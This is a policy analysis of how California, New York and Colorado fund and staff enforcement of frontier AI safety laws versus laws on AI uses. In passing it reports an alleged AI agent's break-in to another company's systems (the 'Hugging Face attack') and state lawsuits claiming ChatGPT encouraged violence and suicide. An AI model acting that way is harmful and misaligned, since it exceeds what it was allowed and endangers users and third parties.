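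Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, is closer to an application-level case because the state alleges that ChatGPT encouraged harmful and violent behavior. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state cited an admission by the company's catastrophic-risk team that safety testing of GPT-4o had been "squeezed". GPT-4o came out in 2024, before any American frontier law existed, so the suit shows that a developer's statements can be useful, but not that a frontier law produced them. The suit suggests that frontier reports will help more in chatbot cases, where the quality of a developer's testing may be in dispute, than in hiring cases.

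A frontier investigation may not give other teams much private information either. California says in its complaint that OpenAI answered the attorney general's subpoenas mainly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages.

The EU AI Act helps investigators more directly. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that model providers must give companies that build on their models the information they need to understand the models' limits and meet their own legal duties. If a national authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office for help. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office must then supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. The high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027, so nobody yet knows how well this will work. Each request will also take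 some of the AI Office's time.

### Common cause

In *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (2024), Arnold and Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued that people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms were fighting each other while technology companies opposed both. They described government agencies as typically underfunded and short of staff who understand AI. They thought both camps should support higher public-sector pay, faster hiring, better methods of measuring AI risks, independent audits and a public system for tracking incidents. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* also blamed industry lobbying and suggested that large technology companies benefit when their critics argue among themselves.

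A failed California bill shows how legislators can create duties without paying for the staff to carry them out. SB 69 would have required the attorney general to set up a team with expertise in AI. Its author said that state institutions lacked the capacity and expertise to fully understand AI. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025), the Senate passed the bill 35–0 and no group had registered opposition. The committee also listed a dozen pending bills that would give the attorney general new AI rules to enforce, on subjects including pricing algorithms, automated decisions, chatbots and elections.

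SB 69 probably stalled because of its cost. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025) reported that the Department of Justice wanted 28 positions, which would cost the general fund $3.8 million in the first year and $7 million a year after that. The department said it could not carry out the bill without new money. The committee held the bill back nine days after the hearing date on that analysis (CalMatters, *SB 69*, 2025). In the same year, California enacted SB 53 and a law on companion chatbots, so legislators added duties of both kinds without passing the bill for a team that could have helped with both. This fits the common-cause view better than the claim that frontier work took resources from other enforcement.

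Both kinds of law can also face the same opponent in court. Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, describes xAI's lawsuits against Colorado's AI Act and against a California law that makes developers of generative AI publish summaries of their training data. xAI argues that the California law takes its trade secrets and forces it to speak. That law is not a frontier safety law, but Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, warned that opponents could use xAI's constitutional arguments against other AI transparency requirements. A broad ruling for xAI might therefore threaten both the frameworks published under SB 53 and the notices that Colorado requires from employers. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, had published the training-data summaries and had not sued. Federal pre-emption, in which Congress overrides state law, could also weaken both kinds of law.

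If a common cause is the main explanation, states without a frontier law should enforce application-level laws about as little as states with one. Budgets for both kinds of work should also tend to rise and fall together.

Yet a shared shortage can make rivalry worse. In the hypothetical office with ten investigators, the frontier case displaced 30 complaints because nobody had funded extra staff. Advocates who agree that an attorney general needs more technologists may disagree about what those technologists should do first, especially if the legislature funds three positions instead of 28. Politicians can also treat the two kinds of law differently. Cease and colleagues note that in 2025 Governor Newsom signed SB 53 but vetoed SB 7, a bill on employers' use of AI, citing "overly broad restrictions". But he also signed the companion-chatbot law, so he was not simply choosing frontier rules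 over rules on uses.

### Where the views part

Five questions separate these views from one another and from the claim that the two kinds of law compete:

1. When the same officials enforce both kinds of law, as in California, does frontier work take their time away from other cases or make them better at those cases?
2. Can money for frontier supervision, such as New York's fee on developers, move to application-level enforcement, or the other way round?
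3. Does a state without a frontier law, such as Colorado, give its application-level law more money and staff?
4. Do separate agencies, as in Illinois and the European Union, prevent competition, or do they still compete for budgets and specialists?
5. Does political attention to catastrophic risk draw legislators away from laws on particular uses, or does it help both kinds of law to pass?

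## Whether the same officials enforce both kinds of law in California

SB 53 is the only state frontier law in force so far, and Attorney General Rob Bonta enforces it alongside laws on chatbots, privacy and deceptive business practices. If enforcing frontier laws takes staff away from other AI cases, the effect should appear first in his department, the California Department of Justice.

### The cost of SB 53

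In August 2025, the department expected SB 53 to cost it about $1.1 million in the 2025–26 fiscal year and $2 million a year after that. According to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations, the money would pay for outside consultants and eight positions in the Consumer Protection Section, including attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries.

It based that estimate on the July version of the bill, which gave the attorney general more to do than the final law does. He would have received developers' incident reports and summaries of their independent audits, and he could have issued regulations changing which developers the law covered. On September 5, legislators amended the bill to send the incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services instead, drop the audits and remove his power to issue those regulations.

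These changes lowered the estimate for the Department of Justice. *Senate Third Reading* (Bennett, 2025), an analysis for members of the Assembly, reported that the department's costs would depend largely on whether the attorney general sued anyone. Hiring staff for lawsuits might cost at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Office of Emergency Services might need a few million dollars a year for its new duties.

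For 2026–27, Governor Newsom proposed eight permanent posts at the Department of Justice for SB 53, which was more than the lower estimate and the same number as before the incident reports moved. The California Assembly Budget Committee (2026) listed the work as reviewing whistleblower complaints, writing the annual report on them and enforcing the law. The department also expected to spend $250,000 on technical consultants. The Office of Emergency Services would get two posts, bringing the two requests to ten posts and $2.8 million.

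One possible explanation is that the department had always expected investigations to take more time than incident reports. Legislative staff wrote in the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) that the department's requests for new laws roughly matched earlier estimates. For SB 53, the request roughly matched the July estimate but not the September one.

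The table compares these requests with two others related to laws that the department planned to enforce through consumer-protection law. AB 853 concerns labels and other data showing where images, video and audio came from, including whether AI made them. It is closer to an application-level law than to a frontier one. AB 56 concerns social media warnings rather than AI, but enforcing it would require some of the same kinds of lawyers and technical experts.

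| Law | Department | Posts requested | Money requested for 2026–27 | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (frontier developers) | Justice | 8 | $2,204,000 | General fund |
| SB 53 (frontier developers) | Emergency Services | 2 | $618,000 | General fund |
| AB 853 (origin of digital content) | Justice | 4 | $1,210,000 | Unfair Competition Law Fund |
| AB 56 (social media warnings) | Justice | 2 | $595,000 | Unfair Competition Law Fund |

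If Brookings is right that there are five to eight large developers, the department's request for eight employees amounts to at least one per developer. It asked for only four to enforce AB 853, which covers AI companies, large online platforms and makers of cameras and other recording devices.

Newsom requested no money for the department to enforce SB 243, the companion-chatbot law he signed in the same year as SB 53. SB 243 lets injured users bring their own lawsuits, so legislators may have expected the department to do less. The lack of a request therefore may not reflect a preference for frontier work.

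All these figures are the governor's proposals for the department, and they don't show whether legislators approved the posts or the department filled them. Staff of both budget subcommittees recommended leaving the requests open in the spring, and Newsom and legislative leaders announced a final agreement on June 26, according to the California Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026).

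The proposed money would also have arrived six months late. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but the new posts would have started in July, with the new fiscal year. Unless the department found money elsewhere, its existing staff had to cover the work until then. Frontier work was most likely to take staff time from other cases during those months, though it may have taken little if few whistleblowers came forward.

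### Separate sources of money

The proposed staff for SB 53 and AB 853 would not compete directly for the same money, because the general fund would pay for the SB 53 staff and the Unfair Competition Law Fund would pay for the AB 853 staff. The Unfair Competition Law Fund collects penalties from consumer-protection cases and pays for new investigations and lawsuits.

California's Legislative Analyst, the legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, warned that years of expected deficits left no room in the general fund for new permanent commitments. The warning was about firearms enforcement, where more general-fund money would probably mean less for existing programs. The same reasoning applies to SB 53, which needs about $2.1 million every year, but the resulting cut could fall on any state program and would not necessarily affect AI enforcement.

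The analyst also noted that California typically charges an industry fees to cover the cost of regulating it. Doctors and accountants pay such fees, but SB 53 imposes none on AI developers.

Senate budget staff reported that the balance of the Unfair Competition Law Fund would fall from $216 million at the end of 2024–25 to $39 million a year later and $1.9 million in 2026–27. The largest identified reason was a $150 million loan to the general fund in 2025–26, which followed a $130 million loan the year before. The state plans to repay the money around 2027–28. If consumer enforcement runs short of money before then, these loans are a more likely cause than SB 53.

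### Who enforces the rules on uses of AI

Other agencies do much of the application-level work in California. The Civil Rights Department handles discrimination in hiring, and regulations that took effect in October 2025 explain how discrimination law applies to automated hiring tools. Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have created a separate law on employers' use of AI.

The California Privacy Protection Agency and the attorney general will both enforce the state's rules on automated decisions. These rules don't apply until January 2027, so there are no cases yet to compare with enforcement of frontier safety laws. The agency has its own budget, which Senate Subcommittee 4 took up at a March 12 hearing (CalMatters, 2026 transcript), a week after Subcommittee 5 was due to consider the Department of Justice's. Both budgets still had to fit into the same final agreement.

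Since January 2025, state law has barred health insurers from letting software alone deny care as medically unnecessary. The Department of Managed Health Care and the Department of Insurance enforce this rule against the insurers they oversee. Cease and colleagues explain that another law, AB 489, prohibits AI chatbots from posing as licensed medical professionals. The boards that license those professions can enforce it.

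Even when the Department of Justice handles several of these subjects, different teams of lawyers may bring the cases. Its Public Rights Division has twelve sections, including separate ones for consumer protection, civil rights, health care and workers' rights. The table matches each AI subject to the section most likely to bring a case. The department's 2025 estimate supports the match for SB 53, and the others are inferences from what each section does.

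| Subject | Main agency outside the Department of Justice | Justice section most likely to sue |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports | Consumer Protection |
| Companion chatbots | None | Consumer Protection |
| Automated decisions under privacy law | California Privacy Protection Agency | Consumer Protection |
| Hiring software | Civil Rights Department | Civil Rights Enforcement, or Worker Rights and Fair Labor |
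| Health insurers' software | Department of Managed Health Care and Department of Insurance | Healthcare Rights and Access |

The same office therefore enforces both kinds of law, but the overlap within it is probably narrow. A frontier investigation could take a consumer lawyer away from a chatbot case. It is much less likely to delay a rejected job applicant's complaint, because the Civil Rights Department has its own investigators.

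The incident reports add little to this overlap because they go to the Office of Emergency Services, which does not enforce rules on hiring or lending. The office's other new work includes helping cities and counties plan for household pets during evacuations, for which Newsom requested three posts in the same budget, compared with two for SB 53.

Even where different lawyers enforce the two kinds of law, they could rely on the same technical experts. In its request for AB 853, the department said it lacked the legal and technical resources to evaluate AI-generated disclosures, detect violations and investigate deceptive AI practices on the scale the law required. A technologist hired for that work could probably help with a frontier case too.

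For now, the department plans to hire outside consultants for much of this expertise. SB 53 has its own consultant budget. For AB 56, the department expected to pay experts $500 to $1,000 an hour or more, for a total of about $150,000 a year. Using separate consultants reduces competition for one in-house engineer's time, as long as the money lasts and suitable experts are available. It also weakens the argument that enforcing each kind of law helps with enforcing the other, because the department may lose much of what a consultant learns in a frontier investigation when she leaves.

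The failed SB 69 would have spread expertise more widely. According to the California Assembly Appropriations Committee (2025), the bill's 28 posts would have gone to the Public Rights Division, the Criminal Law Division, the general counsel's office and the department's operations staff. The bill's budget also included continuing training, so more lawyers might have learned to handle AI evidence without waiting for the same specialist.

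### Lawsuits that fit neither category

Bonta's largest known frontier AI case doesn't appear to depend on SB 53, the state's frontier law. On November 16, 2026, he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and what the state calls inadequate safeguards in its testing. The case concerns loss of control over advanced models, one of the main dangers SB 53 was meant to address. But the cover page of the California Department of Justice complaint cites only the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws.

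The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, such as the misleading safety assurances the state alleges. The nuisance law, a section of the Civil Code, lets public officials act to stop a public nuisance, a condition that harms or endangers the community at large. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to end the dangerous conduct and pay civil penalties.

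SB 53 may have been poorly suited to the attack. Bennett explained that the September amendments limited some categories of reportable incident to those that caused harm. An AI agent's break-in to another company's computers could fall outside those categories if it injured no one. In August 2026, after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because a violation of another statute can support an unfair-competition claim.

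California could have brought the nuisance and deception claims without SB 53, its frontier safety law. Any staff time those claims take from other work is therefore due to policing frontier developers, but not clearly to SB 53. Still, counting only cases brought under SB 53 would leave out the department's most demanding frontier work.

The complaint names eight lawyers besides Bonta: one senior assistant attorney general, two supervisors and five deputies. It does not name their section, but the unfair-competition claim suggests that at least some are consumer lawyers.

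The department's staffing request for illegal online gambling gives a sense of what the eight lawyers on the OpenAI complaint could otherwise do. It asked for two attorneys and a legal secretary to handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years. The eight lawyers may spend only part of their time on the complaint, but a long case could still occupy people who might otherwise pursue several smaller companies.

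More cases like this may follow. Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that OpenAI said the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. If other labs have identified the same problem, Bonta could have grounds to investigate them too, and eight new posts might not be enough.

The suit could also help pay for application-level enforcement, because penalties under the Unfair Competition Law can go into the fund that Newsom wants to use for AB 853. A large award against OpenAI might support investigations of unlabeled AI images, although the money would probably arrive years after the lawyers had done the work.

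Other states have sued OpenAI mainly over what ChatGPT does to its users. Florida was the first, in June 2026. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, describes a case about deceptive practices and harm to residents, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. Florida sued this leading AI developer without having a frontier safety law.

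Eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Their complaints describe delusions, dangerous medical advice and failures to discourage suicide and violence. A state's consumer-protection lawyers routinely handle claims that a company misrepresented its product, so these cases probably use the same kind of staff as California's suit.

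They are closer to application-level cases, because they concern a chatbot's effects on its users. But the defendant is also a frontier developer, and evidence about how it tested its models could matter in both kinds of suit. Bonta had dealt with OpenAI over chatbots well before the Hugging Face attack. In September 2025, he told Bloomberg that he had spoken with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide (*California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms*, 2025). An office that already knows a company's products and managers can have an advantage when it starts its next investigation.

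### Whether frontier work has displaced other cases

There is no good evidence so far that frontier work has reduced application-level enforcement in California. The clearest sign would be consumer lawyers leaving chatbot or privacy cases for the OpenAI suit. The complaint lists the lawyers working on that suit but doesn't show whether they left other cases to join it.

The department as a whole was shrinking slightly when Newsom proposed the SB 53 posts. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reported that the department would have 6,093 posts in 2026–27, 11 fewer than the year before, and $19 million less from the general fund. It attributed the fall in general-fund money to various technical and workload adjustments. Other teams may have lost posts while the frontier team gained eight, but the totals don't show whether application-level teams were among them.

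Lawsuits against the federal government are a much larger demand on the department's lawyers. Between July 2024 and June 2025, the department spent 92,212 hours and about $20.4 million on work related to the current federal administration. At 1,600 hours per person a year, that is the work of about 58 people. The eight SB 53 posts would supply only 12,800 hours, some of them from analysts, IT specialists and secretaries.

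Some of the federal work also falls to the teams most likely to bring application-level cases. The Public Rights Division handles some of the federal lawsuits on discrimination, civil rights and access to health care. If a civil rights lawyer has no time to investigate biased hiring software, a federal case is therefore a more likely reason than SB 53.

For 2025–26, the department expected to need $34 million for this work but had $16.7 million in its budget. Newsom proposed releasing another $10 million, which would still leave it $7.3 million short, more than three times the annual cost of the SB 53 posts. If managers had to cover that shortfall with existing staff, the effect on other cases could easily hide any smaller effect from frontier work.

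Consumer lawyers in the California Attorney General's Office were already suing Meta and TikTok over social media's effects on young people. Like the case against OpenAI, these are large cases against wealthy companies that can afford long litigation.

The department may already have the records needed to answer the question. It counted the hours it spent on federal work, so it presumably tracks staff time by subject. If it published similar figures for the Consumer Protection Section from before and after the Hugging Face investigation began, outsiders could see whether staff spent less time on chatbot and privacy cases as they spent more on the OpenAI case.

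## Whether money can move between the two in New York

California's governor proposed to pay for SB 53 from the general fund. New York will charge frontier developers, so supervising them should take less from the budgets that support other enforcement. But the charge may not cover lawsuits against those developers, and the officials it does fund work in a new office that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed to cover a much wider range of technology.

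### How the charge on developers works

When Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she had already agreed with the legislature to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Section 1428 of the amended act makes large developers pay for their own supervision.

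An office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which mainly regulates banks and insurers, will administer the act. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the department must divide "all direct and indirect costs" of administering the act's obligations among large frontier developers in "pro rata shares". Direct costs would include the salary of an official who reads incident reports, and indirect costs would include part of what the department spends on rent, computer systems or payroll staff.

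The act does not specify what the shares should be proportional to. The department could divide the bill equally or charge more to developers with higher revenue or more models. Pozza and colleagues note that the new office can write rules, and it may use them to set the formula.

The choice matters to each company. Suppose the office costs $6 million a year and three large developers must pay for it.

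| Invented developer | Annual revenue | Equal shares | Shares by revenue | Shares by revenue if costs rise to $9 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 billion | $2 million | $0.6 million | $0.9 million |
| B | $30 billion | $2 million | $1.8 million | $2.7 million |
| C | $60 billion | $2 million | $3.6 million | $5.4 million |

Either formula raises the full $6 million. The act doesn't cap the charge, so if a serious incident raises the office's costs to $9 million, the developers owe another $3 million and taxpayers owe nothing.

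Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they pay nothing. Members of the public can send in reports too, which the office may choose to review. The large developers' payments therefore also cover work on reports from smaller developers and the public.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share. If it never files, the office can fine it $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The fine is much less than the $2 million equal share in the example, but the office can also collect whatever the developer owes, so refusing to file saves no money.

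Because the charge covers only the RAISE Act, the department would have to split the cost of anyone who also worked on other laws. If an AI expert earning $150,000 spent three days a week on frontier reports and two on chatbots, developers should pay $90,000 of her salary and another budget should pay $60,000. Shared equipment is harder to divide, because the act does not explain how to calculate indirect costs. A secure computer system for developers' confidential reports, for example, might also hold files from other cases. Other programs might gain a little from sharing equipment, but they could not fund a team of investigators that way.

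### Who pays when the attorney general sues

The office can impose its own penalties for statements that are missing or contain false information, and for unpaid charges. For more serious violations, such as a large developer's failure to follow its own safety framework, Attorney General Letitia James has to sue. A long lawsuit could easily cost more than reading the reports that led to it, and the act is unclear about whether developers must pay for the lawsuit.

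The wording could allow the charge to pay for the attorney general's lawsuits, but it seems more natural to read it as covering only the Department of Financial Services' own costs. The department makes the charge to cover "operating expenses", and the attorney general is a separately elected official who runs her own office. A developer billed for the cost of a lawsuit against it would also have an obvious reason to challenge the charge in court. The case for the broader reading is that suing a developer for breaking the act is arguably part of administering its obligations, and that "all direct and indirect costs" is a broad phrase.

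On that reading, a big frontier case would draw on the same budget as the attorney general's other work, as it may in California. Penalties from a successful case would not necessarily replenish that budget, because the act does not reserve them for enforcement.

The charge should still save the attorney general some work. The oversight office must review developers' incident reports and consider passing them to her, so staff paid for by developers will do much of the early screening. But *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported that Attorney General James's office had also issued an alert about a whistleblower portal for technology workers who know of dangerous and potentially illegal AI development. If those tips go straight to her lawyers, the lawyers will have to screen them without help from the developer-funded staff.

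James has also assigned both kinds of law to one team. On November 17, 2026, she announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET). According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), the unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. It will also help enforce laws that require chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thinking, restrict chatbot features that could harm children, and ban the distribution of harmful intimate images, including AI-generated ones.

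ASSET will also lend technical expertise to other investigations in the attorney general's office. Supporters of California's SB 69 wanted this kind of shared team, and it carries the same risk that a frontier case will take up the specialists' time.

The timing could make this worse in the first year. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and further protections for children who use chatbots follow in June, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026). If ASSET opens a large frontier case in the spring, fewer of its staff will be free when the children's rules take effect. How much this matters depends on the unit's size, but StateScoop reported neither a budget nor a headcount. James chose Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in her Economic Justice Division, to lead the unit. If the rest of its staff also come from existing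 divisions, those divisions will lose experienced lawyers unless James replaces them.

### DIGIT and its two jobs

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which Hochul proposed on January 13, 2026, will administer the RAISE Act. Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026) described it as a new body that would enforce a range of AI regulations. The National Law Review linked its work to recent laws on online safety, social media, algorithmic pricing, AI-generated performers and chatbots, and noted that the announcement gave no details of its structure or authority. In February, Kaitlin Asrow (2026), the acting head of the Department of Financial Services (DFS), wrote in testimony for the *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget* that DIGIT would be "a stand-alone office supported by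 DFS".

By August, the RAISE team was clearly part of DIGIT. That month the department advertised two senior DIGIT jobs, *Assistant Director for Operations, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* (2026) and *Assistant Director for Policy, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* (2026). Both report to a deputy director for RAISE.

DIGIT's firmest legal duties come from the RAISE Act. It must publish a list of the large developers that have registered, receive summaries of their internal risk assessments and review incident reports. From January 2028 it must also write an annual report, in which it can recommend changes to the law. It can also add reporting requirements. On other subjects, its role seems to be more one of coordination, since the attorney general enforces the state's law on AI companions, for example. DIGIT could therefore spend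 most of its early effort on frontier developers, even though Hochul presented it mainly as a response to problems with online platforms and chatbots.

Hochul asked for $21.2 million to create DIGIT. The New York State Senate Democratic Majority's *Staff Analysis of the 2026-27 Executive Budget* (2026) says DIGIT would oversee frontier developers and companies that collect and sell personal information (data brokers). The analysis also mentions $7 million for the office's staff but doesn't make clear whether this was part of the $21.2 million. The Department of Financial Services as a whole would have grown by 52 full-time-equivalent positions, to 1,493, but it was also taking on new insurance work, so we can't tell from that increase how large DIGIT would have been.

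Legislators gave DIGIT about half of what Hochul wanted. The New York State Senate's *Adopted Budget Report* (2026) puts the final amount at $10.4 million and says legislators also left out the governor's data-broker law. Under that law, brokers would have had to register with the department, and the department would have built a system for people to request the deletion of their data. The report gives no reason for the smaller budget, but dropping this program probably explains a good part of it.

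Data-broker rules are privacy rules, but like application-level AI laws, they protect individuals from ordinary commercial practices. The budget offers little evidence that the frontier law survived at the expense of the data-broker rules. Legislators rejected several of Hochul's other proposals for the department at the same time, including protections for people who cosign student loans and insurance discounts for cars with dashboard cameras. Data brokers would also have paid for their own supervision through a pro rata fee, so dropping the rules should have freed little or no money for frontier work.

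### One spending limit for both jobs

The budget documents do not show where DIGIT's $10.4 million comes from. They count it under "All Funds", a total that includes tax revenue, fees and federal money. The developer charge should eventually cover the RAISE team's share. But the charge, set out in section 1428, takes effect with the rest of the act on January 1, 2027, so the department presumably had to pay for any recruitment and registration system before then from money it already had.

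Even when the charge is in force, the department will need the legislature's permission to spend what it collects. New York's constitution requires an appropriation for any payment from state funds, whether the money came from taxpayers or an industry. This requirement matters if DIGIT's frontier and other work share a single appropriation.

Suppose the RAISE team costs $6 million, as in the earlier example, and DIGIT may spend $10.4 million in total. That leaves $4.4 million for DIGIT's other work, including chatbots and algorithmic pricing. If a serious incident raises the RAISE team's costs to $9 million, developers repay the extra $3 million through the charge, so taxpayers don't bear it. But DIGIT then has only $1.4 million left for its other work unless it gets permission to spend more.

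The department could probably avoid this in a single bad year, because its operating budget is more than $500 million and it may be able to use money from elsewhere. Hochul's January proposal would have made it easier to move money. The New York State Senate Democratic Majority said the proposal contained new language allowing "the unlimited transfer of appropriation authority". Such a transfer changes how much a program may spend, but it would not let the department bill OpenAI for an investigation of a dating app.

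A long-term squeeze on the state budget could do more damage. Hochul's proposals would leave an estimated gap of $6 billion in 2027–28, rising to about $12.5 billion two years later, according to the same analysis. Cutting the RAISE team would save taxpayers almost nothing, because developers repay its costs, so budget officials looking for savings at DIGIT would have more reason to cut taxpayer-funded work. Application-level enforcement could then shrink while frontier supervision continued at full strength. The deficit and the difference in funding would be the cause, and repealing the RAISE Act would not give the other programs more money.

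### How far hiring has got

DIGIT made its first full-time hire a little over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect. Spangler reported that on September 21, 2026, Hochul announced that Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake, would be deputy director and run the rollout. Applications for the two assistant director jobs had closed four days earlier.

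Those advertisements suggest that the department was still deciding how to build the team. The operations director would plan its staffing, budget and computer systems, and oversee contractors. The policy director would manage "AI experts and policy staff". Both jobs offered between $127,507 and $160,911, plus $4,000 for staff in and around New York City. Both required at least ten years of relevant experience, though a degree could replace part of it. The governor's appointments office and the state's budget division also had to approve appointments. Leading AI companies can pay people with this background far more, so the department may depend on candidates who want public service or an unusual job.

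DIGIT nevertheless opened registration by mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers must register by January 1. DIGIT had so few full-time staff in the autumn that it probably relied on other people in the department to prepare the forms and systems. Any time they spent on the RAISE Act left less for their usual work, which may have included supervising banks and insurers.

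This could affect application-level enforcement because the Department of Financial Services also deals with AI in insurance. Asrow said that in 2024 she had developed guidance on the use of AI in deciding whom to insure and how much to charge. If DIGIT needs an experienced examiner who understands AI, the staff who check insurers' software would be obvious candidates.

### The virtual-currency team as a precedent

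The department has built a specialist team before. From 2022 until she became acting superintendent in October 2025, Asrow ran the division that licenses and supervises virtual-currency companies, such as cryptocurrency exchanges. She told legislators that its virtual-currency team tripled in size under her. The division issued 11 pieces of guidance and collected more than $200 million in enforcement actions.

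New York also paid for that supervision with a charge similar to the one in RAISE. In 2022, legislators let the department charge licensed virtual-currency companies for the cost of supervising them, as it already charged banks and insurers. The department therefore has experience dividing its costs among companies and using the money to hire specialists.

Growth in the virtual-currency team does not seem to have stopped the department from taking on other subjects. It issued its guidance on AI in insurance during the same years. More recently, the bureau that investigates insurance fraud increased its staff by 28 percent in six months. This is modest evidence that new money can let several specialist teams grow together without crowding one another out. But it comes from an official who was defending her record and asking for a larger budget, and she gave no figures for teams that may have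 stayed the same size or shrunk. She also did not say how large the virtual-currency team was before it tripled, so the number of people added is unclear.

Frontier AI oversight is also harder to staff. A bank examiner already knows how to check a cryptocurrency exchange's reserves or money-laundering controls, but very little in banking supervision would teach her to judge whether a developer has properly tested a model's knowledge of biological weapons. The virtual-currency team had several years to grow, while DIGIT must start reviewing incident reports a few months after its first hire.

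### New York City's law on hiring tools

The charge on developers cannot fund enforcement of the best-known application-level AI law in the state, because New York City enforces that law. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the law, Local Law 144 of 2021, a first in the nation. An employer in the city may not use an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023.

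State auditors found that enforcement was weak. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025), the Office of the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in the period they examined. Problems with 311, the telephone line residents use to reach city agencies, may partly explain this, since three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about such tools never reached the department.

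The 17 possible violations were unproven, and 32 companies are a small sample of the city's employers. Still, a few borderline judgments can't explain the gap between one and 17. The audit shows another danger of waiting for complaints, since even candidates who know about a tool may fail to reach the right office.

The RAISE Act cannot have caused any of this, because the enforcement that the auditors examined took place before Hochul signed it. The staff responsible also worked for the city, which has its own budget. If the city's record is still poor in 2028, the act will remain an unlikely explanation. DIGIT and ASSET share no lawyers or money with the city department, and could at most outbid it for a few technologists.

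The city would find it difficult to charge employers the way the RAISE Act charges large developers. The state can bill a handful of developers that must register with it, but the city would first have to find the thousands of businesses that might be using hiring software. Charging the companies that sell the software, much as Hochul proposed to charge data brokers, would be more practical. It would give the city money for investigators without taking any from frontier supervision.

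## How Colorado funded an application-level law without a frontier law

New York City's hiring-tool law was weakly enforced before New York State had a frontier law. Colorado offers a fuller test, because it has passed several application-level AI laws and no frontier safety law. If frontier work were the main reason application-level laws lack money, Colorado should have funded its laws noticeably better than states with both kinds.

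MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* counts Illinois's SB 315, which legislators passed in 2026, as the third state frontier law, after California's and New York's. Vivek (2026) summarized that year's legislation for the Colorado legislature's nonpartisan staff in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, which lists new laws on automated decisions, chatbots, AI in psychotherapy and health insurers' use of AI, but none on catastrophic risk.

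Colorado came closest to a frontier law with HB 25-1212, a whistleblower protection bill. The text published by the Colorado General Assembly covered developers that had trained a model at a computing cost of at least $100 million. According to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25-1212 Fiscal Note* (2025), workers could have disclosed substantial risks to public safety and sued employers that punished them for it. The bill died in May 2025. Analysts had expected it to need no appropriation, so it would probably have taken few resources from other AI enforcement even if it had passed.

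### A 2024 law with no money for enforcement

Governor Polis signed SB 24-205 in 2024 despite reservations. The law was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which the use of an AI system leads to people being unlawfully treated worse because of a trait such as race, sex or age. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, developers and deployers of high-risk systems would have had to take reasonable care to avoid such discrimination. The law also called for risk-management programs, annual impact assessments and reports to the attorney general when discrimination was discovered.

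Enforcing these duties would have required a lot of reading and investigation, but legislators provided no money for it. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25B-1008 Fiscal Note* (2025) records that the estimate for SB 24-205 included no resources for any state agency, because the bill did not clearly apply to any computer system that agencies then used. That explains why a benefits agency would need no money to comply, but not why the attorney general would need none to investigate private lenders and employers. Colorado Legislative Council Staff also assumed in 2024 that companies would obey the law and that very few court cases would follow.

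Complying with a law and enforcing it are separate costs. A state agency that uses AI to make decisions about people is itself a deployer and may need staff to document and test its system. The attorney general needs different staff to find violations by other organizations.

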